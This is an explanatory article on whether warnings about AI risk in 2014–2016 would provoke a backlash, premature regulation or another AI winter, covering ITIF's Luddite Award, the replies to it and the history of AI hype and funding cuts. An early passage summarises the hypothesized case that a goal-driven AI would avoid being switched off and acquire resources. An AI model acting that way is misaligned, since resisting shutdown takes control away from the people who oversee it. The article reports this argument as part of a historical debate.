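# The fear that warnings about AI risk would cause a backlash, overregulation or another AI winter

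## What researchers feared, and what set it off

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall sharply after high expectations fail. From about 2014, some AI researchers, company executives and policy advocates worried that public warnings about AI becoming too powerful might cause another one. They also worried that such warnings would push lawmakers into hasty regulation or turn the public against the field.

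The warnings were about superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Long before the dispute, in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes his passage alongside one in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage.

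The risk claim is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out the usual reasoning, which does not require a machine that hates anyone. If a system picks whichever actions best complete its task, avoiding the off switch becomes a subgoal, because being switched off would leave the task unfinished. Acquiring resources becomes a subgoal for similar reasons. The more capable the system, the harder it may be to repurpose or stop. A warning is a public statement of the risk claim. The two need separate names because whether the claim is true does not determine whether a warning does damage.

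### The warnings of 2014 and January 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if people built machines more capable than themselves and how to make the outcome good. Better-known people took up the theme within months. On 24 October Elon Musk, who runs the space company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He also compared developing AI to summoning a demon in the belief that one can control it, which gave the Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) its headline. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported him saying that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national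 and international level. Of the remarks made that autumn, this one bears most directly on the fear of early regulation.

In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the software that helped him to speak. The BBC's article, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also included a calmer view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for a long time, but conceded that nobody could know whether a machine beyond human intelligence would help us, ignore us or destroy us. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also said publicly that he was concerned.

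None of these men worked in AI research, and their critics often said so. The next event came largely from inside the field. On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers began three days of discussion about AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston group, organised the meeting and invited no reporters so that people could speak freely. On 11 January it released an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, put the number of first signatories at over 70. The total has since passed 11,000.

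The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making AI systems robust and on making them do what people want. It does not mention extinction, so people could sign it without accepting that AI might cause it. The signatories included Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. The longer research agenda that accompanied the letter did discuss superintelligence and loss of control, among many other topics, including unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars.

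Much of the press reported something more alarming. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily criticised this coverage, in particular the headlines at CNET and BBC News. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the columnist that one of its purposes was to calm the hysteria journalists were stirring up. Superintelligence, he said, was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. But the column needed a correction within days, after Musk announced that he would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with the institute handling the grants, and talked about scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. The columnist admitted underplaying the institute's interest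 in superintelligence. The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but the institute did have the concern they wrote about.

Russell and colleagues write that people had called their agenda, and the concerns behind it, "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". Before the end of the year, a Washington think tank nominated the people warning about AI risk for its Luddite Award, a mock prize named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. "Luddite" is now an insult for someone who opposes technology.

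### Why researchers distrusted grand claims

An AI professor who had received one of the institute's grants tried to explain his colleagues' reaction in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). In February 2016 Bostrom had spoken at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he had not earned. Etzioni got a supportive laugh from the audience when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that this was unavoidable given the subject. The professor thought most of those present shrugged and went back to work.

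He explained this through the field's history. From the 1950s on, early AI research produced impressive results on small, artificial problems, which raised hopes. The methods then failed to scale up to messy, ambiguous real-world problems, and the field got a bad name in universities and lost funding. Researchers who came through this wanted above all to be respectable. Some dropped the label "AI" and said they worked on machine learning. Others kept the label but chose narrow technical problems on which they could show progress, such as the automated scheduling that the Hubble Space Telescope has used. To them, speculation about machines surpassing humanity looked like the kind of overstatement that had already damaged the field, even though the predictions were now gloomy.

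This is good evidence of a mood that the professor was in a position to know, but it doesn't show that AI researchers expected the warnings to bring on another winter. He never makes that prediction. He says that his colleagues avoided anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype, a rule about their own conduct that they could follow without any theory of how other people's hype would affect funding. He also undercuts the rule a little. Caution about grand claims had led most AI researchers to dismiss the line of work that led to deep learning, the technique behind the successes of the 2010s, until a few stubborn people made it succeed.

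Researchers had shown the same caution before Bostrom's book and before Musk or Hawking said anything. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel of 25 people to study the long-term future of AI. Its work included examining concerns about the loss of human control and sorting the "myths and potential realities" in public anxieties. Etzioni was a member, as were Andrew Ng, later known for dismissing the risk claim, and Sebastian Thrun, who went on to develop Google's driverless car. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

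Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They observed that forecasts of utopia and of catastrophe both frightened people, because both involved radical change. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, while drawing attention to AI's benefits and to nearer-term problems. The panellists still agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. But according to Slate Star Codex, David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design smarter machines and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

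The panel feared that loose talk would frighten the public, but Horvitz and Selman do not connect that fear with money, and their report does not mention an AI winter. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2008 and 2009 had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped'". He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. The panel had been calm partly because progress was slow when it met. AI scientists at the time openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

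The second early discussion took place on 9 August 2013 in Beijing, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international meeting. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) listed the panel as "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired it. In his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell (2013) called success the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, answered in *The one sure prediction* (Kautz, 2013) that the only sure prediction is that all predictions will prove wrong. But he added that people can see a future coming only when it is almost upon them, so the window for changing it is short.

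Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, another of the speakers, wrote down what she remembered a few weeks later. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson 2013) describes an intense but cordial discussion, much of it about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist said that catastrophes destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson replied that groups were getting bigger. Thrun was extremely optimistic and seemed to want the audience not to be afraid. The hall was full on a Friday afternoon, fuller than for many of the main lectures, so the engineers were interested in the subject. Bryson does not record anyone objecting that the discussion could cost the field its funding, but she says she was already forgetting details, so someone may have raised it.

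### Three predictions and a shortcut

The worry consists of three predictions about what a public warning would cause. In each, the warning leaves AI research worse off, but through the actions of different people.

The first fear is that warnings will lead to disappointment. A warning that AI may overpower humanity implies that AI will be enormously capable, perhaps soon, so investors, governments and the public come to expect more. If AI then falls short, funders feel deceived and withdraw their money. For this to happen, the warnings must have raised expectations noticeably beyond what companies' own promises and products had already done, and AI must disappoint. If the systems keep improving, funding won't collapse this way, however wild the warnings were. The relevant evidence is investment figures, the record of what AI systems could do at each date, and the reasons earlier funders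 gave for pulling out.

The second prediction is that warnings will frighten lawmakers into premature regulation, meaning rules written before anyone knows what a technology will do or which harms it will cause. Useful research would then slow or move elsewhere. The fear had some basis, because Musk had explicitly asked for oversight, but most people who took the risk claim seriously in 2015 were asking for much less. Slate Star Codex reduced the sceptics' case to two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demanding bans on AI research was idiotic, and maintained that the leaders on the other side agreed with both. Testing the prediction means reading laws and the debates that preceded them to see whether legislators acted because of the risk claim or because of privacy, jobs or fraud, whether the rules were premature, and whether they did much harm.

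The third prediction is that warnings will frighten the public into a backlash against the field, meaning organised or widespread hostility that changes votes, purchases, laws or someone's personal safety. Polls can show whether people are afraid, but a person may tell a pollster that AI is alarming and still use it every day, so testing the prediction also requires evidence of what people did. Fear of extinction must also be separated from anger about lost jobs or a bad product. Within the field, Etzioni and a co-author argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous software agents unless their makers had some credible means of making them safe. On that view, unsafe systems endanger AI's reputation more than talk about them does.

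Each prediction depends on different people doing different things, so any of them can fail while the others come true. One can also lead to another, as when an angry public presses its representatives for a law. But there is some tension among them, because disappointment requires AI to fall short of the warnings, while lasting public fear is easier to explain if AI keeps impressing people. Someone who expects both at once needs to explain how they fit together.

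In the direct variant of the worry, funders hear that AI might be catastrophic and stop paying, without waiting for a disappointment, a law or a public outcry. The nearest thing to it in Prospect concerns a proposal, made at a scientific meeting in February 2016, to devote 10 per cent of the AI research budget to studying AI's effects on society. The professor wrote that, with funding tight, AI researchers might not look kindly on people who wanted to divert part of it. That is a smaller fear, of losing a share of the money to another kind of research. The first visible effect of the warnings on anyone's budget was Musk's $10 million in January 2015, but that money went to research on keeping AI beneficial and reveals little about other laboratories' budgets. The direct variant is the easiest version of the worry to test, because a rise in funding after the warnings counts against it immediately.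 The disappointment prediction can survive years of rising budgets, because in that version funding rises before it falls.

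## The 2015 Luddite Award and the replies to it

Robert Atkinson stated this direct version of the worry at a public event in Washington on 30 June 2015. He was the founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for policies to speed up innovation and does no machine learning research. His prediction was therefore a policy advocate's view of how legislators and the public would react to frightening talk, a subject a Washington think tank may well know more about than a laboratory does.

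### The panel of June 2015

The notice for the event, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), contrasted the concerns of Elon Musk and Bill Gates with the opinion that such fears were "ungrounded in reality and detrimental to technological progress". ITIF combined two separate complaints here, that the fears were unfounded and that they were harmful, and continued to do so.

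Atkinson shared the stage with four people who worked on AI or its risks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had chaired the Beijing panel two years earlier. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. Manuela Veloso taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon, and Ronald Arkin was a roboticist at Georgia Tech. They were not a neutral sample of the field. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) notes that Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute and that he and Veloso both held its grants.

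Atkinson wanted more AI research, perhaps three times as much. He told the audience that talking about AI in apocalyptic terms was "going in the exact opposite direction", according to InsideSources, a policy news service. ITIF's own summary, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, gives his prediction more fully. If people harped on the threats and described doomsday scenarios, money for research could dry up, or a backlash could follow that would "inevitably" halt progress. Atkinson thought a backlash was only possible, but he was sure that one would stop progress if it came, and the summary gives no reason for that certainty.

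He also agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions. According to one news report, Atkinson went further and held that if the risk was too high, people should turn back, however important the benefit. The report ran in slightly different versions at Medill, the news site of Northwestern University's journalism school, and at the trade publication CIO. Both versions paraphrase the remark rather than quote it, and it seems at odds with everything else he said that day, so it is weak evidence of his views.

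The AI researchers disagreed with one another about as much as they did with him. Russell said that AI would become a threat only if people made it one, and that too few people were working to prevent that. He compared the problem to climate change and nuclear weapons, where damage can become irreversible, and he wanted research to continue with the option of halting it before it got out of control. Soares complained that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, while hardly anyone worked on making it conform to human goals. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" he said, as FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported.

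Veloso doubted that anyone would combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine in the foreseeable future, though language models have since gone a long way towards doing so. She said that every technology carries some danger, even a hair dryer, but she also asked for more research money to build protections into AI. Arkin thought it was too early to worry about superintelligent machines, yet he was the harshest of the four about his own profession. "We are an arrogant crew," he said, and he told the audience that they could not leave these questions to AI researchers or roboticists. He later suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their work, though he did not want an ethics panel to judge the answers. The panellists guessed that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in anywhere from 5 to 150 years.

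Arkin and Veloso were sceptical about superintelligence but still wanted more scrutiny or more safety work. Atkinson nevertheless treated his guests as a single group. He rebuked them for earlier statements that he thought told policymakers and the media "that we could all die", and he accused some of them of advocating Luddism. Soares conceded part of the point, saying that he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator. He also replied that even a five per cent chance of extinction would matter enormously, but this addressed whether the warnings were justified rather than their effects, which were Atkinson's complaint.

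### The nominations

On 21 December 2015 ITIF announced ten nominees for its second annual Luddite Award and invited the public to choose a winner online. It defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", as quoted in Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015). ITIF (2015) wrote that neo-Luddites had given up sledgehammers for something more powerful, bad ideas, and that they worked to persuade policymakers and the public that innovation caused social and economic problems.

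The first entry in the press release from ITIF (2015) was "alarmists", including "respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", who were touting an AI apocalypse. It was the only entry listed simply for what people said about the future. The second was the campaign to ban "killer robots". Six of the ten were governments or public officials who had limited or blocked something, such as the states that banned red light cameras or the California governor who vetoed radio tags in driving licences. The paper industry and the Center for Food Safety were listed for fighting particular products.

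The 2014 nominees had also included pundits who claimed that robots were killing jobs. But the winners that year, ITIF (2015) reported, were the states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so the foundation had sided with Musk's company a year before it nominated him.

The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) reproduced much of Atkinson's case. He wrote that doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support more funding for AI research. He said that if the negative campaign continued, funding could dry up, except for "money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

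The line about the godfather gives the mechanism that was missing in June. A politician who votes for a research budget gets little credit if the research goes well and would get terrible blame if it went as the warnings described, so he votes against it or attaches conditions. This is a reasonable guess about political incentives, and it requires only that the politician fear blame, not that he believe the risk claim. But Atkinson named no legislator who had reasoned this way. The exception for control money also changes the prediction, because budgets could hold steady or even grow while shifting towards safety. Atkinson counted that shift as a loss, although six months earlier he had supported funding for safety measures.

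He also told Gizmodo Australia that full machine autonomy was "more like a century than a decade" away, so it was too early to worry about Skynet, the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films. On this view, society was being harmed now by discussion of something that nobody alive would see.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell replied three days later, together with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) divided ITIF's case into three claims and addressed each.

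ITIF had called the people behind the safety agenda Luddites and "AI detractors". Russell and Tegmark found this bizarre, because thousands of AI researchers had endorsed that agenda in two open letters, one in January 2015 and a later one against offensive autonomous weapons. They argued that the label would also fit Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the theory of control, since both had said that machines more capable than humans could cause trouble. If those two were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, "then the word has lost its meaning". They wrote that the aim was to ensure that AI research continued by keeping AI beneficial, and pointed to $10 million for such research from Musk and another $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation.

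The signatures on the January letter prove less than Russell and Tegmark wanted them to. The letter was mild enough for sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni to sign. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence*, called it neither alarmist nor reactionary, and listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig among its signatories. The letter is good evidence that the safety agenda was not hostile to AI, but it doesn't show that thousands of researchers agreed with Musk about summoning a demon, which was the sort of talk Atkinson objected to.

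ITIF argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would harm both the field and national security. According to Gizmodo Australia, Atkinson had written that robots could replace soldiers on the battlefield and might even reduce civilian deaths. Russell and Tegmark compared the AI researchers who wanted a ban to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biology and chemistry had continued to flourish, and President Nixon had argued that the biological ban would not weaken the United States. This is the best evidence in their reply because it had already happened in two other sciences. However, those bans covered only one use of a science, while Atkinson's prediction about frightened funders concerned AI as a whole.

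They summarized the third claim as saying that long-term safety research was unnecessary and might reduce AI funding. They objected to Atkinson's statement that the remoteness of superintelligence "should not be debatable", since scientific questions are debatable by definition and surveys of AI researchers gave answers ranging from fairly soon to never. The hardest problems might take decades to solve, so even a distant danger could justify starting now. They also argued that without such research, AI might be slowed by a local failure that shook public confidence, like the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market.

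Russell and Tegmark were perhaps a little unfair to Atkinson, given what he had said in June about safety precautions. But he had since described research on controlling AI as the unwelcome part left over once the useful funding was gone, so they had some reason to read him that way.

Finally, they wrote that investment in AI had risen to record levels during the two years of warnings, and that the largest new commitment was partly Musk's. That was OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT, which had launched that same month with a promised $1 billion. The rise in investment counted directly against Atkinson's prediction that funds would dry up, though it can't rule out a later fall.

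### The award and Atkinson's concession

In January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won the award with 27 per cent of a month-long public vote on ten candidates. The announcement does not include the number of votes, and anyone could take part, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

The award formally went to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries", but the press made it more personal, as in The Independent's headline *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Atkinson said in the announcement that ITIF did not consider either man personally a Luddite ("No, of course not") and called them pioneers of science and technology. He added that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. He objected that inflammatory remarks, such as the one about the demon, were likely to erode support for research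 and adoption because such talk "spooks policymakers and the public".

He put it more gently in a comment to the technology site CNET, which ITIF (2016) reprinted. He called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" and said it was not inappropriate to ask that people develop AI safely, but added, "The problem is their tone scares people."

The best case for the award rests on the effects of Musk's warnings, not his career, and much of the mockery of the award missed this. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* listed his rockets, his electric cars and his plans for settling Mars. WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) also contrasted the prize with his reusable rockets. Atkinson had already granted all of that. A man who builds rockets can still frighten a legislator about AI, and he may do it more effectively than a crank would, because people listen to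 him.

### What the label did to the argument

By ITIF's own definition, a Luddite *seeks* to hold technology back, and Atkinson agreed that Musk and Hawking were not trying to do that. The award therefore makes sense only if the word refers to consequences rather than motives, and that requires evidence of consequences. In January 2016, Atkinson's only evidence was his own sense of the political mood. He could show that the warnings were vivid and that newspapers repeated them, but not that anyone had cut a budget or turned down an AI product because of them.

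The conduct of the people he was criticising doesn't support the label either. Musk was paying for safety research and had just helped to found OpenAI, a laboratory to build AI. Both The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo Australia pointed out that ITIF's statement left this out. Someone who believed Musk's warnings might have had more reason than ITIF to complain about OpenAI, since it was one more group racing to build what he feared. Russell had spent his career in AI, and none of the June panellists opposed AI research. Musk had asked for regulatory oversight, Russell wanted to be able to stop if AI research was heading towards a bad outcome, and the weapons letter called for a prohibition, but these were requests for limits on particular uses or under particular conditions. Whether such limits were wise was worth debating, but calling people Luddites didn't help that debate.

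The word "Luddite" shifted the argument from how machines would behave to whether the people giving the warnings were loyal to AI. A person can investigate whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off without knowing who raised the question. But ITIF had questioned its opponents' loyalty, and they naturally defended it, so a good part of Russell and Tegmark's reply consists of eminent names and sums of money. These show that the people giving the warnings supported AI, but they are not evidence that the warnings were true.

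Lewis Perelman, who has written on innovation policy, made a broader complaint in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, which first appeared in February 2016. He had some sympathy with ITIF's impatience and agreed that many scares, such as those about vaccines, were bogus, but he argued that the honest response to a distorted worry was to point out the error. He compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire ridiculed public spending, often on research, from 1975 to 1988. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, believed that the fear of public humiliation had made researchers less willing to take risks, so ITIF was defending innovation with a method that had a reputation for harming it.

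Perelman also pointed out that the original Luddites had no objection to innovation in general. They broke the machines that threatened to put them out of work, and their fear was realistic. He expected the award to provoke opposition rather than quiet it, and imagined a rival group handing out "Frankenstein Awards" to careless enthusiasts. But he thought the prizes had drawn little attention so far, so it would be a mistake to credit them with silencing anyone. He also made personal attacks of his own, suggesting that ITIF might have wanted to please the technology companies that, he said, provided most of its funding, and remarking that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science that he knew of. Atkinson's scientific record doesn't settle whether Musk's warnings did harm, and neither do Musk's achievements.

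The quarrel over the word "Luddite" reflected a real disagreement about tone. Atkinson wanted people to raise safety without scaring anyone. Russell and Tegmark took this as a suggestion that researchers should hide risks to humanity rather than endanger their funding, which Atkinson had not said. But it is hard to see how anyone could state the risk claim accurately, extinction included, without frightening anyone. His advice would be easy to follow on a milder subject, but here it implies either that the warnings should leave out their main point or that the point is wrong, and whether it is wrong depends on the evidence about machines.

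### Weavers and nuclear engineers

Etzioni, an AI researcher, supported the charge of Luddism. He wrote that people had been scared by every new technology, "from the weavers throwing their shoes in the mechanical looms" to those who now feared killer robots. He thought that people did not know what a new technology would do to their livelihoods and their sense of self, so their "fearful minds fill in the details". He does not use the word "Luddite" in this passage, but the weavers are a clear reference to the Luddites. Russell quoted the passage in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and took it as an accusation against Musk and Hawking.

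Atkinson described what the warnings would cause, whereas Etzioni described what had caused them. If Etzioni was right, the fear came from ignorance and would have appeared whatever the facts about AI were. That is a reason to look carefully at a warning, especially one from somebody outside the subject. It can't show that the warning is false, because frightened people are sometimes right, as the weavers were about losing their trade.

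Russell replied that ignorance was a poor explanation for the concerns raised by Turing, Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He wrote that calling such people Luddites was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that a fission reaction needs controlling. He gave the same answer to the complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. Etzioni had made this complaint, and so had Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who told Musk that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell thought this was backwards, because without large benefits nobody would build the technology and there would be no danger to discuss. And if the risks are not dealt with, the benefits won't arrive, as the nuclear industry found after its accidents.

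The comparison works well for Russell, a specialist who was proposing changes to how engineers design AI systems, but less well for Musk's warning about a demon. A nuclear engineer who discusses control is talking about a known reaction in an existing reactor, and can specify where the control rods go. In 2015 nobody had a superintelligent machine to inspect. Etzioni could fairly have answered that someone who predicted the end of the world from reactors nobody had designed would not be a nuclear engineer.

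Russell had already dealt with part of this objection in 2016, when he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in reply to a piece by Etzioni on expert opinion. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is coming, but not that AI researchers were wrong in 2016, since experts have also been right to dismiss many things.

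Russell labeled his opponents too. When the AI100 report of 2016, a long survey of the field by a panel of experts, said superhuman robots were probably impossible, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against supposed attacks. His explanation is plausible and fits the mood of a field that had lost its funding before. But he offered it only as a suspicion, and like Etzioni's comparison with the weavers, it explains a belief by the believer's loyalties.

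In a response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni agreed with Dafoe and Russell that both sides should avoid personal attacks, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still dismissed the claim about AI risk. Later that month he told an audience in Seattle that doomsday headlines distracted people from real concerns such as lost jobs and autonomous weapons (GeekWire, 2016). He said that he and other AI scientists had written to President Obama to oppose such weapons. In 2015, ITIF had nominated campaigners against "killer robots" for its Luddite Award.

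## Could warnings cause an AI winter?

Robert Atkinson expected frightened politicians to stop funding AI research. Researchers who remembered earlier winters feared a slower process, in which warnings raise expectations, the systems fall short, and funders withdraw their money. Funders could instead lower their expectations and keep funding the work.

The chain can break at any of these points. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race but gave no date, so a listener could believe him and still expect nothing special from next year's products. A listener who takes the danger seriously may also decide not to invest in AI, as Atkinson predicted, which would prevent a boom. How funders respond to disappointing results from AI is easier to study, because it has happened several times.

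It is also odd to feel let down when a scientist's prediction of catastrophe turns out to be wrong, since that is good news for everyone. Listeners may trust the scientist less in future, but unlike the backers of a company that fails to deliver the software it promised, who lose money, they lose nothing unless they invested because of the warning. So warnings can cause this kind of winter only if somebody turns them into a reason to invest.

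### LeCun on hype

In October 2013, the San Francisco start-up Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, up to 90 per cent of the time (Vicarious 2013). It presented the result as passing a first Turing test. Yann LeCun, then at New York University, attacked the announcement on Google+. He wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people "made wild claims", often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver, and that a backlash followed each time. This had already happened twice to neural networks, his own speciality, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s.

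The psychologist Gary Marcus spread the remark further by quoting it in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), a New Yorker essay that criticized a run of excited front-page stories in The New York Times about "brainlike" computers. Marcus thought that such stories produced enthusiasm in the short term but often led to disappointment. Four years later, he argued that overselling deep learning risked "seriously dashed expectations" and another winter, according to MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018).

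LeCun's post appeared some months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a year before Musk talked about summoning a demon. He was complaining about start-ups that exaggerated their products and journalists who believed them. He advised reporters to ignore vague claims unless the company had excellent results on a widely accepted benchmark, a standard test that lets outsiders compare systems. Reporters couldn't apply that advice to warnings about machines that don't exist yet, so his post supports the idea that hype causes winters but leaves open whether warnings count as hype.

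Someone copied the post to a mailing list for developers of NuPIC, a brain-inspired software project, and one reply helps to explain why the hype continues. Its writer, who signed himself Jeff, wanted to under-promise and over-deliver. He thought his group could be patient because there was only one way to build intelligent machines, and time would prove them right. He contrasted this with the race between the social networks MySpace and Facebook, which either could have won, and where pushing hardest and marketing best was an advantage. AI companies now compete for customers and capital much as those two did. A company that exaggerates keeps the money it raises, while the whole field shares the damage to AI's reputation.

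### Winters as a reason to relax

LeCun mentioned winters again in December 2015, but to make a different point. He was speaking at a symposium with Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, at the machine learning conference then known as NIPS. Neither wanted to spend time on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly equivalent to a human mind. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports that both referred to the likelihood of another AI winter, in which researchers would hit a wall that might take years or decades to get past. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri.

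In this argument, the winter is a reason to think AGI is distant. It would come because research got stuck, whether or not anybody had warned the public. Conn wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which was on the other side of the debate, and she paraphrases the remarks about a winter without quoting them. But her paraphrase is specific about the research wall and includes no blame for the people giving warnings. Ng even said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to do it himself.

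A person can believe both that research will stall and that hype will make the stall more painful. If hype causes winters, researchers can prevent one by speaking more carefully, but if technical limits cause them, careful talk can only limit the disappointment. Marcus, who was on the same panel, feared hype more than most and still wanted preparation for "better AI" as well as for AGI.

### The 1960s promises and the first cuts

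Early AI researchers did make the sort of claims LeCun had in mind. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

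Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated how bold the early predictions were. Simon's famous prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep many jobs, because machines would have a smaller advantage in them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent thought adult human-level AI was more than fifty years away and only 27 per cent expected it within twenty. The bold promises came from a few famous people, and funders may well have paid more attention to them than to the average researcher.

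One of the optimists was I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" later became central to the warnings. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both forecasts failed. Good was describing the kind of machine Bostrom would later write about, so his forecasts are a natural test of whether talk of superintelligence can cause a winter by itself. But the funders who made cuts in these years gave much more ordinary reasons.

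The first funding cut was to machine translation. In 1966 an American advisory committee known as ALPAC found that no computer had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The cut affected only this one application, and the committee's complaint was that the product did not work. Some insiders had already noticed this, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1963 called the results of machine translation "only mediocre".

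Neural networks lost almost all their research funding soon afterwards. Newspapers had greeted the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1957, as a revolution, but in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions of such networks had severe limits. This was the first of the two neural-network deaths LeCun describes. Hype had raised hopes, as he says, but the funding dwindled mainly because of two AI researchers' mathematical proofs, and the press and public fear had little to do with it.

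### The Lighthill report

The most famous cut was in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. He finished his report in July 1972, and it was published in 1973.

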